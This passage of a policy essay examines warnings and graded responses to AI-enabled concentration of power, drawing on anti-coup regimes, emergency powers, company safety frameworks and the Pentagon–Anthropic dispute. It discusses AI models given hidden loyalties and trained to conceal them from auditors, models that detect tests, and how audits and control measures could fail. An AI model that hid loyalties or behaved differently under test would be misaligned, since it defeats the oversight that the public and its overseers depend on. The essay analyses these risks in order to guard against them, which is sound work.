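The Gambia and Chad don't fit the claim. In The Gambia the offender was an incumbent, and in Chad a sudden seizure of power went unpunished. It is more accurate to say that these bodies act when there is a clear event with a date and the country isn't too important to offend. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, two political scientists who compared suspensions across many international organisations, found that states with more geopolitical power were more likely to escape suspension.

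The gap matters because erosion is now the more common danger. Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg estimated in 2019 that erosion accounted for about 70% of the democratic declines since the mid-1990s. In these cases, elected leaders weakened democracy step by step, usually under a legal pretext.

Self-interest helps explain the pattern. Any president could be the victim of the next coup, so a rule against coups protects all of them, whereas a rule against abolishing term limits threatens their hold on power. In 2015 ECOWAS considered limiting all its presidents to two terms but dropped the plan when the Gambia and Togo, whose leaders had been in power for 20 and 10 years, objected.

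Members of a body that monitors AI would have similar interests. The heads of AI companies would readily support an alarm for hackers who steal a model, since that could happen to any of them, but they would be less keen on one for a chief executive who gains sole control of a model. Governments would likewise find it easier to monitor companies than their own security services.

It is uncertain whether anti-coup rules prevent coups. A 2016 study by Jonathan Powell, Trace Lasley and Rebecca Schiel linked the African Union's rules to a decline in African coups, but soldiers took power at least ten times between August 2020 and November 2025. The rules may still have deterred other plotters, but they don't stop an army that expects to outlast a suspension.

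### Turning slow changes into events

A monitor of AI power concentration can copy the clear trigger, but needs to apply it to gradual changes too. ECOWAS does this by barring its members from making substantial changes to election law in the last six months before a vote without the consent of most political actors. A government can have good reasons to change the law, but observers can easily check whether it did so within the six months. The same period could apply to changes in who controls the AI systems used by the police, the army or the election authority.

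A monitor might also count smaller events, opening an inquiry when a government takes three steps within two years that weaken the checks on its power. In Hungary, Orbán's majority limited the constitutional court's power over budget laws in November 2010, passed a restrictive media law in December, and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, effective January 2012. This rule would have triggered an inquiry ten years before the EU sent its findings.

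The rule's obvious weakness is hindsight, because anyone who knows what happened next can find three steps that fit. The rule would also have flagged Hungary's new government. In July 2026 its majority ended the president's term early and reintroduced an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed four of them. Counting dismissed judges doesn't show whether a government is attacking the courts or trying to repair them.

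The rest of the reform is a better clue. The same constitutional amendment limits members of parliament to three terms and reduces the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, so a later government could change more laws without one. It therefore restricts the people who passed it as well as their opponents. An inquiry could check whether a change in AI oversight does the same. If a president dismisses the board that oversees police AI, it matters a great deal whether the new board can suspend the president's own systems. A count of events doesn't show this, so it should trigger an inquiry and not a sanction.

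### Leverage and votes

The EU could act against Hungary because it already controlled funding that Hungary wanted. The OAS had little to withhold from Venezuela except a seat at its meetings. ECOWAS had real economic power, but closing the border with Niger also hurt traders in Nigeria and Benin, which made the sanctions hard to keep up.

A government loses this kind of leverage over an AI supplier as it grows more dependent on that supplier. It can hold back payment from a company that serves a few offices, but it can hardly do so from one that guides its drones. The power to withhold something therefore has to be written into the contract or the law before the first warning. The EU's expiry rule is also worth copying. Hungary stood to lose another year's money each December unless it reformed, and the loss did not require a new vote that Hungary could use to bargain.

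Excluding only the accused member from a vote is not enough, because two accused members can shield each other when a decision must be unanimous, as Poland and Hungary showed. A panel on AI should therefore exclude every member with an open case of the same kind and decide by majority. It also shouldn't count abstentions as opposition. If the OAS had required two-thirds of the votes cast, the 19 to 4 vote on Venezuela would have comfortably met the threshold for suspension.

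### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a member state, an AI developer has no seat to lose in a regional body. It can also move some of its work to another country, much as the three Sahel states left ECOWAS. The sanctions on Hungary lasted until an election replaced the government, but the public cannot vote out a company's leaders. If the founders hold a controlling share, outsiders would have to wait for a change of ownership, a court order or a new law.

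The leading AI powers are also beyond the reach of these regimes. Hungary depended on EU money, whereas the United States pays about half of the OAS's regular budget. China belongs to no regional organisation that could suspend it for breaching democratic rules. Taiwan and the Netherlands control essential steps in making advanced chips, which gives them some influence over the United States and China. But they have no agreed procedure for using it to protect democracy, and both rely on the United States for their security.

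The model fits countries that use advanced AI but don't build it. The EU could treat the loss of human control over AI in a public procurement office as a risk to its budget under the existing regulation. The AU could list a ruler's use of AI-run security forces to stay in office after losing an election as an unconstitutional change of government, although its rules arguably cover this already. Such steps would protect many people but wouldn't constrain a president or company at the frontier of AI.

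## What a warning should lead to

A warning about AI power concentration is useful only if somebody can act on it. The host needs a graded response that starts with steps mild enough to take on a doubtful alarm and ends with steps that are hard to reverse.

| Step | Legal power needed | Who holds it today | Speed | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | None for public figures, a statute for confidential ones | Anyone, for public figures | Days | A correction is easy, but a reputation may not recover |
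| Duty to explain | A statute with a deadline | US agencies must answer GAO's recommendations within 180 days; AI companies have no such general duty | Weeks to months | Nothing to undo |
| Compulsory data request | Power to demand records before proving an offence | Competition authorities and the European Commission, over companies | One to three months | Officials can't unlearn what they have read |
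| Independent audit | Right to inspect systems and records | GAO for most US agencies; the Commission for AI models on the EU market | Months | The auditor can leave at any time |
| Legislative hearing | Subpoena | Committees of Congress and of many parliaments | Weeks, or years if a witness refuses | Nothing to undo |
| Temporary halt to one deployment | Power to suspend a system | Courts, the Commission for models on the EU market, and government buyers under their contracts | Days to weeks | Easy, if the system can simply restart |
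| Structural remedies, such as a break-up | Competition law or a new statute | US courts; competition authorities in the EU and UK | Years | Very hard |

Most of these powers exist for other purposes, which limits what a monitor could do with them. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information on their AI partnerships within 45 days, and it published a report a year later. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting anyone of breaking the law, which makes them suitable for following up an early warning, but it can't send them to an army or a police force. The European Commission can have independent experts examine a general-purpose model and can require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. A scientific panel can prompt this with a formal alert. But the Commission's powers probably don't cover a system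 that a developer uses only internally.

A power that depends on a president's order can also end suddenly. President Biden issued an order under a 1950 law on defence production that made developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

Hearings are quick only when witnesses cooperate. The House of Representatives subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. Orders to stop an activity can work much faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. The authority then published its conditions for lifting the order, and the service returned on 28 April. In the United States, many federal contracts have a clause that lets an agency stop a supplier's work for 90 days.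 An agency can use the clause quickly enough, but the official who would have to do so may be the person under suspicion.

Structural remedies take the longest. The US Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A year later the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, though he ordered it to share some search data with rivals. British law allows a break-up without a finding of wrongdoing, which would suit power that builds up gradually. The UK competition authority used this law in 2009 to order the airport company BAA to sell three of its seven airports, but the last was not sold until 2013.

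### Matching the response to the danger

The steps don't always have to come in order. If AI doubles the pace of a developer's research this winter, a hearing next spring would be too late. The right response also depends on how the power is building up.

| Kind of concentration | Early response | Stronger response | Poor match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company dominates chips or cloud computing | Data request on which customers get capacity | Duty to supply rivals on equal terms, a blocked merger, or a break-up | Halting a model, which leaves the bottleneck in place |
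| A developer's unreleased systems pull far ahead | Audit that measures the lead | Access for several outside bodies, or a halt to the systems' use in research | A break-up, which takes years |
| AI systems may be secretly loyal to someone | Audit of the model, its training data and its code | Halt in the army and police until the audit is complete | A fine, which leaves the loyalty in place |
| A leader gains personal control of the state's AI | Explanation, audit and hearing | Court-ordered halt, and shared control over the systems' instructions | More suppliers, if all their systems obey the same office |
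| The state slowly comes to depend on AI | Yearly drills without AI | Minimum staffing and a second supplier | A sudden halt, which stops the service |

Competition remedies help mainly with the first kind. Some are structural, like a break-up, while others forbid certain conduct, such as exclusive contracts. A duty to supply customers on equal terms would take away a dominant chip maker's power to decide whose orders come first.

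Forethought proposes putting safeguards against AI-enabled coups in place before a warning comes. Developers would train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with a coup, including by building a hidden loyalty into a later model. Refusals alone won't be enough, because many steps towards a coup resemble ordinary work. For example, someone planning a coup might look for security holes, but so does a company that wants to fix its own. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep logs and review them for patterns across many sessions.

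Auditors can't rely on conversations with a model to find secret loyalties, since someone may have trained it to hide them. Forethought recommends that auditors also see the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the training code with its full history of changes. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each model in several places, which would reveal any later tampering. Fingerprints are easy to make and store, but they can't reveal a loyalty that was already present when the fingerprint was made. An audit may fail if the developer is far ahead of its auditors, or if the AI systems that help with the audit share the hidden loyalty.

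Forethought also recommends sharing access to powerful systems among several bodies, with different rules for different kinds of system. Tools for strategy should usually be widely available. Those for cyberattack and defence should go first to people who protect critical systems, and those for AI research to employees and auditors. Military systems should stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them. Sharing access conflicts with other safety goals, because each additional user of a dangerous system could misuse or leak it. Forethought therefore suggests choosing a few trusted users who don't depend on one another, which seems right for the most dangerous systems.

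Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty or security flaw in one company's systems doesn't affect all their military AI. Forethought adds that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

*The Digital Gorilla* recommends dividing authority over AI among several centres that can check one another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also cite a survey that found AI rules concentrate on the stages after a system is in use. By then, its design may already determine who can control it, and a halt can only switch the system off. An audit that starts during training could still change the design.

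### What AI companies have promised

Some AI companies have written graded responses for their own models. In these if-then commitments, a company names a dangerous capability and promises certain safeguards if a model develops it. None of the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe is specifically about concentration of power.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest. Version 3.4, the latest that Anthropic (2026) listed on 2 December, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work. The fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress could disrupt the "global balance of power". For now, Anthropic measures this only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and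 engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress. Doubling is a demanding standard, because if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around its rules on AI use. These controls would be a real safeguard against a coup, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt them alone. Under its own plan, Anthropic will log all critical AI development work and search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. Its chief executive and one other official normally decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately.

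OpenAI's thresholds are less directly related to power concentration. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for regulators that adds harmful manipulation and loss of control. Google also has a threshold for manipulation, described in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). If a model could speed up AI research to a destabilising degree, Google reviews its safety before using it widely inside the company as well as before release. Someone seeking power could exploit any of these capabilities, but a company may meet its safety standard for all of them while one person controls its best model.

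The companies have also revised their commitments. Before it changed its framework in April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the new version dropped specific tests of persuasion, although recent models had already reached medium risk in that category. Persuasion is one of the abilities Forethought expects to help people seize power.

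Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped this promise in February 2026 but didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. Its current promise is narrower. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It therefore applies when a lead is most dangerous, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

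The research threshold shows how long such a judgement can take. According to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out. METR later found it plausible that models from July had crossed the early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's evidence that Anthropic already had. Later that month, Anthropic said that it met the threshold.

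If-then commitments sometimes lead to action. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks and therefore needed stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). But two weeks earlier, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety framework as Astra approached that level. Anthropic similarly narrowed a security standard in May 2025, exempting attacks by sophisticated insiders eight days before first applying it. Such insiders include the senior staff who could give a model a secret loyalty.

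There may have been good technical reasons for both changes, but a monitor could still adapt ECOWAS's rule against late changes to election law. A company that loosened a threshold within six months of reaching it would have to explain the change publicly, and an outside auditor would assess the model against both the old and new thresholds.

### When a response should end

When a response begins, the host should state the condition for ending it. Otherwise the company or ministry can't know what to fix, and officials can keep a temporary power for as long as they like.

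Anthropic's recent measures show several ways to do this. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has postponed the initial training of its next models from November to January and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on future models.

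The 14-day limit is the easiest to check, but it ends whether or not anyone has found a problem. The pause on releases is tied to a real improvement, but unless Anthropic publishes the level its filters must reach, outsiders can't tell whether the pause ended because the filters got better or because the company wanted the revenue. The decision to resume training depends entirely on the company's judgement.

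In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes that Congress regulate the whole industry (Amodei, 2026). The law would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and a controlled pace of development. It could create some of the missing powers to audit and halt. Its effect on concentration would depend on the details, because limiting every company's pace equally could preserve the leader's advantage.

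For a monitor, the best rule for ending a measure combines a deadline with a test. A halt should expire on a fixed date unless a court renews it, because a deadline makes the halt harder to abuse. It should end earlier if an outside auditor confirms that the cause is gone. Longer-lasting measures, such as extra reporting, should end only after several good readings in a row.

### An illustration from start to finish

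The following case is the author's own illustration, and its figures are invented. A country's police use AI to plan patrols, handle emergency calls and direct officers at demonstrations. The host measures three indicators twice a year.

| Indicator | Watch | Warning | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the normal caseload that staff complete in a drill without AI | Below 70% | Below 50% | Below 25% |
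| Smallest group that can change the systems' instructions | 4 people or fewer | 2 or fewer | 1 |
| Share of unlawful test orders that the systems carry out | 1% or more | 5% or more | 20% or more |

The police enter a band when at least two indicators reach it. The law then prescribes the evidence, the response and the way out.

| Band | Confirming evidence | Response | Condition for standing down |
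|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A check for errors in the police's figures | Publication, and a written explanation within 30 days | Two regular readings in a row with all three indicators outside the band |
| Warning | An auditor repeats the measurements with its own cases | Access records within 10 days, a full audit within 60, then a hearing | The same, with the auditor taking the readings |
| Act | Evidence from a source the audit didn't use | A court halts the affected system for up to 60 days, and the legislature considers structural remedies | For the halt, removal of the cause and 299 unlawful test orders in a row without a failure |

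The readings run as follows.

| Date | Drill | Smallest group | Unlawful orders carried out | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | 82% | 6 | 0.5% | None |
| March, year 2 | 64% | 4 | 1.5% | Watch |
| September, year 2 | 46% | 2 | 2% | Warning |
| November, year 2 (audit) | 49% | 1 | 23% | Act |
| March, year 3 | 55% | 3 | 0% | Warning |
| September, year 3 | 61% | 3 | 0% | Watch |
| March, year 4 | 72% | 5 | 0% | Watch |
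| September, year 4 | 74% | 5 | 0% | None |

In March of the second year, the host publishes the readings, and the interior ministry explains that experienced staff have retired. By September the drill result has fallen below half, and it takes only two administrators to change the systems' instructions. An auditor repeats the measurements and confirms the warning.

The full audit finds a worse problem, an emergency account that lets the minister's office change the instructions without anyone's approval. The earlier test orders had come from ordinary officers, so the auditor now sends 200 unlawful orders in the minister's name. The systems carry out 46 of them, nearly all about demonstrations. The company that runs the servers then supplies its records, which show that the minister's office used the account on the nights before three opposition rallies.

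In early December a court halts the system that directs officers at demonstrations, and human commanders take over. AI continues to handle patrol planning and emergency calls, because staff can do only about half the work without it and a complete halt would endanger the public. Meanwhile, the legislature passes longer-term measures that require a second supplier to take over part of the work within two years and the police to hire enough staff to reach 70% in the drill.

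The ministry closes the emergency account, and any change to the instructions now needs three people, one of them a judge. The system must then pass 299 test orders in a row. A system that still obeyed 1% of unlawful orders would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05), compared with 13% for 200 orders. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect tests, so the auditor mixes the test orders with real ones. The system passes, and the halt ends after 49 days. The warning remains in force until September of the third year and the watch until September of the fourth.

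A government could game parts of this, for example by training staff only for the drill or by adding two loyal officials to the group that approves changes. The auditor should therefore choose the drill's date and cases, and the group should include at least one person the minister can't dismiss.

### If the actor can ignore the response

A government or company that is already strong enough could ignore every step. A president with loyal AI police can disregard the court, and a ministry that can't work without its supplier can't credibly threaten to leave it. A longer list of sanctions wouldn't help, because each one needs someone able to enforce it.

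The reply is that thresholds have to sit early, while courts, staff and rival suppliers can still act. For an indicator that falls as the danger grows, such as the drill result, the latest safe level for the first alarm is

point of no return + monthly fall × months the response takes

In the illustration, the drill result fell from 64% to 46% in six months, or 3 points a month. The halt came about nine months after the first alarm. If the police can no longer manage without the systems once the result drops below 25%, the first alarm has to come at 25 + 3 × 9 = 52% or higher. A watch level of 70% leaves six months to spare, but with readings only twice a year, a drop below 70% could go unnoticed for that long. If the result fell twice as fast, a watch level of 70% would be too low.

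For a structural remedy that takes five years, as the Google case did, the formula gives 205%, which no drill can reach. Slow remedies such as a second supplier, a cap on any one company's share and shared control over the systems' instructions therefore have to be in place from the start. Thresholds that trigger early also cause more false alarms, which is another reason to begin with mild steps.

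A leader could still remove such safeguards later. Forethought accepts this but argues that some of them, such as contract terms that a supplier enforces through the technology itself, cannot be cancelled by one side alone. It also suggests that leaders may never consider seizing power if no clear opportunity arises. That seems plausible for a leader tempted by an easy chance, but less so for one who has planned a takeover for years and can choose compliant suppliers.

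Early thresholds don't help where the checks on power are already gone. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit their proposals to liberal democracies for a similar reason: checks and balances require institutions that can share power. In a country without such institutions, a domestic warning can inform people but can't compel the ruler, so any pressure has to come from foreign governments or from suppliers the ruler still needs.

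## Alarms as pretexts for taking power

A ruler may welcome a warning about someone else's power. For example, a president who announces that an AI company has become too powerful may be right and still want that power for himself.

An alarm is a pretext when the person who raises it mainly wants the powers that the response would bring. Someone who raises an honest false alarm believes in the danger but is wrong. Because the difference is motive, a pretextual alarm can rest entirely on true facts. The Reichstag fire of 27 February 1933, for example, was real arson, but the emergency decree issued the next day suspended civil liberties throughout Germany and stayed in force until 1945.

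Outsiders can't observe motives, so they have to judge by conduct. An alarm is more likely to be a pretext if the response would do little about the stated danger, if the accuser spares others who pose the same danger, or if the accuser alone decides when the response ends. None of these signs is proof, since honest officials also overreach.

An alarm is also less informative when the person raising it stands to gain from the response. In the earlier example, where 1% of cases are dangerous, about 14% of the monitor's alarms are true. Suppose a minister with such an interest also flags 80% of dangerous cases, but flags 40% of harmless ones, compared with the monitor's 5%. Over 10,000 cases, he would raise 80 true alarms and 3,960 false ones, so only 2% of his alarms would be true.

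### How emergency powers outlast the emergency

An emergency shifts the burden of explanation from a leader who bypasses parliament to the people who object, and they can look careless if they ask for evidence. Constitutions and security laws also offer exceptional powers, which a leader can use against the people who could revoke those powers. The leader then decides whether the danger has passed. Alarms about AI would be especially hard to check, because much of the evidence would be classified or a trade secret.

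Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crises themselves may cause part of this difference, because they can weaken a democracy whatever its leaders do.

Tunisia had a severe wave of Covid-19, a weak economy and a deadlocked government when President Kais Saied invoked Article 80 of the constitution on 25 July 2021. He dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament for 30 days. Crowds celebrated, although closing parliament did nothing to help the hospitals. Article 80 required parliament to stay in session during an emergency. After 30 days, the speaker or 30 members could ask the constitutional court whether the danger persisted, but Tunisia's politicians had never managed to set up that court. Saied extended the measures indefinitely in August and began to rule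 by decree in September. By the end of March 2022 he had dissolved the council that oversaw the judges, and then parliament.

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. He blamed "anti-state forces" and complained that the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, had impeached officials and cut his budget. The martial law commander banned political activity, and troops went to the Assembly and the election commission. Yoon later justified sending troops to the commission by pointing to security flaws that the intelligence service had found in its computers in 2023. The flaws were real and a reason to repair the computers, but nobody showed that anyone had used them to change an election result.

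Under South Korea's constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. Within about two and a half hours of Yoon's declaration, 190 of the 300 members had reached the chamber, some by climbing the fence, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025.

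El Salvador's government had a much better case for emergency action. Gangs killed more than 80 people over a few days in March 2022, and the legislature approved a 30-day state of emergency that suspended rights such as access to a lawyer after arrest. Official homicide counts fell from over 1,100 in 2021 to 114 in 2024. But the legislature kept renewing the emergency every month, long after the killings had largely stopped. By the end of 2024 the authorities had arrested more than 80,000 people. President Nayib Bukele said about 8,000 of the people released since their arrest were innocent. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

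| Case | Stated danger | Who could end the measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia, 2021 | Epidemic and political deadlock | A court that did not exist | Rule by decree within two months |
| South Korea, 2024 | "Anti-state forces" | A majority of the Assembly | Over in about six hours |
| El Salvador, 2022 | Gang killings | A legislature that the president's party controlled | Monthly renewals for more than three years |

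The outcome did not depend on how real the danger was. Power became more concentrated in Tunisia and El Salvador, where the stated danger was more serious than in South Korea. South Korea was the only one of the three where an institution outside the president's control could end the emergency quickly. Many South Korean soldiers' reluctance to use force also helped, but that check would weaken if obedient AI systems replaced them.

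### Militant democracy

Sometimes the rival really does threaten democracy. In 1937 Karl Loewenstein, a German legal scholar who had fled to the United States, argued in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights* that fascists were using free speech and elections to destroy both, and that democracies were helping them by insisting on treating all parties alike. He surveyed the laws European states had passed against fascists, such as bans on party militias and uniforms, and accepted that a democracy might have to violate its own principles for a time to survive.

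West Germany adopted a version of this idea after the war. The government or either house of parliament can ask for a ban on a party, but only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one. It banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2017 it refused to ban the far-right NPD because the party, despite its unconstitutional aims, had no realistic prospect of achieving them. A ban therefore requires both the intention and the capacity to do harm. Most indicators of AI power measure only capacity, so a high reading can justify inspecting a company but is weak grounds for treating it as an enemy.

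Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman objected in 2017 that democratic procedures can't settle who counts as an enemy of democracy, because the answer determines who may take part in them, so whoever decides may do so arbitrarily. Alexander Kirshner had defended a milder theory in 2014, in which even opponents of democracy keep their right to participate, and the state restricts them only to stop them from violating others' rights. His version suits a monitor better because it ties the response to specific conduct. Loewenstein was mainly worried about movements on their way to power, whereas Saied and Yoon already held it.

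### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems. The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms for military users, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

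The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the two limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

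Hegseth's accusation was an alarm about private AI power. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, which led to separate court cases.

| | Law of 2010 | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by 2 to 1 |
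| Main finding | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The department had enough reason to see a security risk |

The government's case begins with the chain of command. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (quoted in MeriTalk). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that an army can't plan reliably if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The department also feared that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's moral views. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department didn't want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If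 so, the dispute was mostly about who sets the limits on military use.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court held that the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude was a risk. The majority did not require bad intent. It held that a company can "manipulate" a product merely by skilfully arranging or controlling it, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". The quotation comes from CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical article by a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying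 on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

Anthropic's main factual argument is that once the department has a model, Anthropic can't access it, change it, switch it off or see how it is used. The California court found this undisputed. The government also conceded there that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court pointed to conduct that was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Some agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The court accepted that the department may choose another supplier, but it did not accept that the department may punish a company for its criticism.

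The government's fear of hidden changes is reasonable in general, since a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model before delivery. But any developer could do this, and the ultimatum would not have prevented it, because a new contract does not change what a company can do during training. The ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic had even less to do with the stated risk. That risk therefore looks largely like a pretext for the February measures. A narrower decision to remove Claude from military systems could have been honest, and the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in the exclusion it reviewed.

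On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the company in a brief (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

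### Private power or state power

If the government wins such disputes, a supplier that insists on limits risks losing much of its business, and the executive's own lawyers decide which uses are lawful. The president in Forethought's story, who wants AI systems that put his directives first, would then find suppliers easier to persuade. If the company wins, unelected managers decide how an elected government may use its army. At Anthropic, seven co-founders hold the controlling share.

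A supplier gains more power by refusing when the buyer has fewer alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Anthropic could therefore withhold only its own product, which is far less than a veto over military operations. A sole supplier could come much closer to a veto, which would make the government's argument much stronger.

A supplier's conscience is also a weak safeguard, because the government can turn to other suppliers. Suppose a government wants to use AI unlawfully and has four possible suppliers, each with an independent 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refuse is only about 6% (0.5⁴). If the government punishes the first to refuse, and this lowers each of the others' chance of refusing to 20%, the chance that all four refuse falls to 0.4% (0.5 × 0.2³).

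A law that binds every agency and every supplier avoids much of the dilemma. Congress could decide which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to forbid, so that neither Hegseth nor Anthropic's chief executive would set the limits. It would also have to update existing law, which Anthropic argued in the negotiations was not written for what AI makes possible in surveillance. This solution fails if the president controls Congress, and it may come too late if Congress is slow.

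A monitor can also choose responses by asking who would gain from them.

| Alarm | Response that moves power to the accuser | Response that spreads power |
|---|---|---|
| A company can dictate terms to the army | The president takes over the company's models | A second supplier, and limits on use that the legislature sets |
| A company's unreleased systems are far ahead | A ministry gets sole access to them | Access for several bodies that don't answer to the same person |
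| A president alone controls the state's AI | The supplier may switch the systems off whenever it likes | A court can order a halt, and changes need several people's approval |

### Which safeguards would help

Governments and companies should face the same thresholds wherever the same measurement makes sense for both, as with the size of the smallest group that can change an AI system's instructions. In the Pentagon dispute, a general threshold on the ability to alter a model before delivery would have flagged every supplier and led to inspections of all their models. But someone can draft a neutral-sounding threshold to target a single rival. Before adopting a threshold, a host should test it on past data and publish which companies and public bodies it would have flagged.

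The rule that a response must never transfer power to the accuser is the most important safeguard, and it is fairly easy to apply. Officials can list what the response would newly allow the accuser to do alone. Someone else should hold any power on that list. The rule is hardest to follow when only the executive has the force to stop a dangerous company. A court could then order the halt and let the executive enforce it, while the company's systems stay switched off or go to an independent custodian. This would take longer than a direct takeover, so the court would need a procedure for urgent cases.

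Expiry dates are weak on their own. Saied ignored his 30-day limit, and El Salvador's legislature routinely renewed its emergency. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each extension should need a larger majority than the last, up to 80%. South Africa's constitution has a simpler rule, requiring a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60% for later ones. A rising threshold gives the opposition a veto in most democracies, but after El Salvador's 2024 election, Bukele's party and its allies held 57 of the 60 seats, enough to meet even the 80% threshold.

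Court review helps only if a court exists, is independent and acts in time. Tunisia had no constitutional court, and El Salvador's governing majority had replaced the constitutional judges in May 2021, ten months before the emergency. In the American case, the department ordered its staff in early March to remove Claude within 180 days. The D.C. Circuit ruled about three weeks after that period ended at the start of September, having refused in April to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. That comparison leaves out the message the designation sent to other suppliers. When an alarm concerns concentrated power, a court should also consider who else the measure may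 intimidate, and should pause steps that are hard to reverse.

The people who warn of a risk should also be separate from the people who act on the warning. Michael negotiated with Anthropic and then described it as a risk in the four-page memo, and his superior, Hegseth, made the decision. In June the department reviewed its own designation and upheld it (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). An outside body could have assessed the risk first, but that would have helped only if the body didn't answer to Hegseth or the president.

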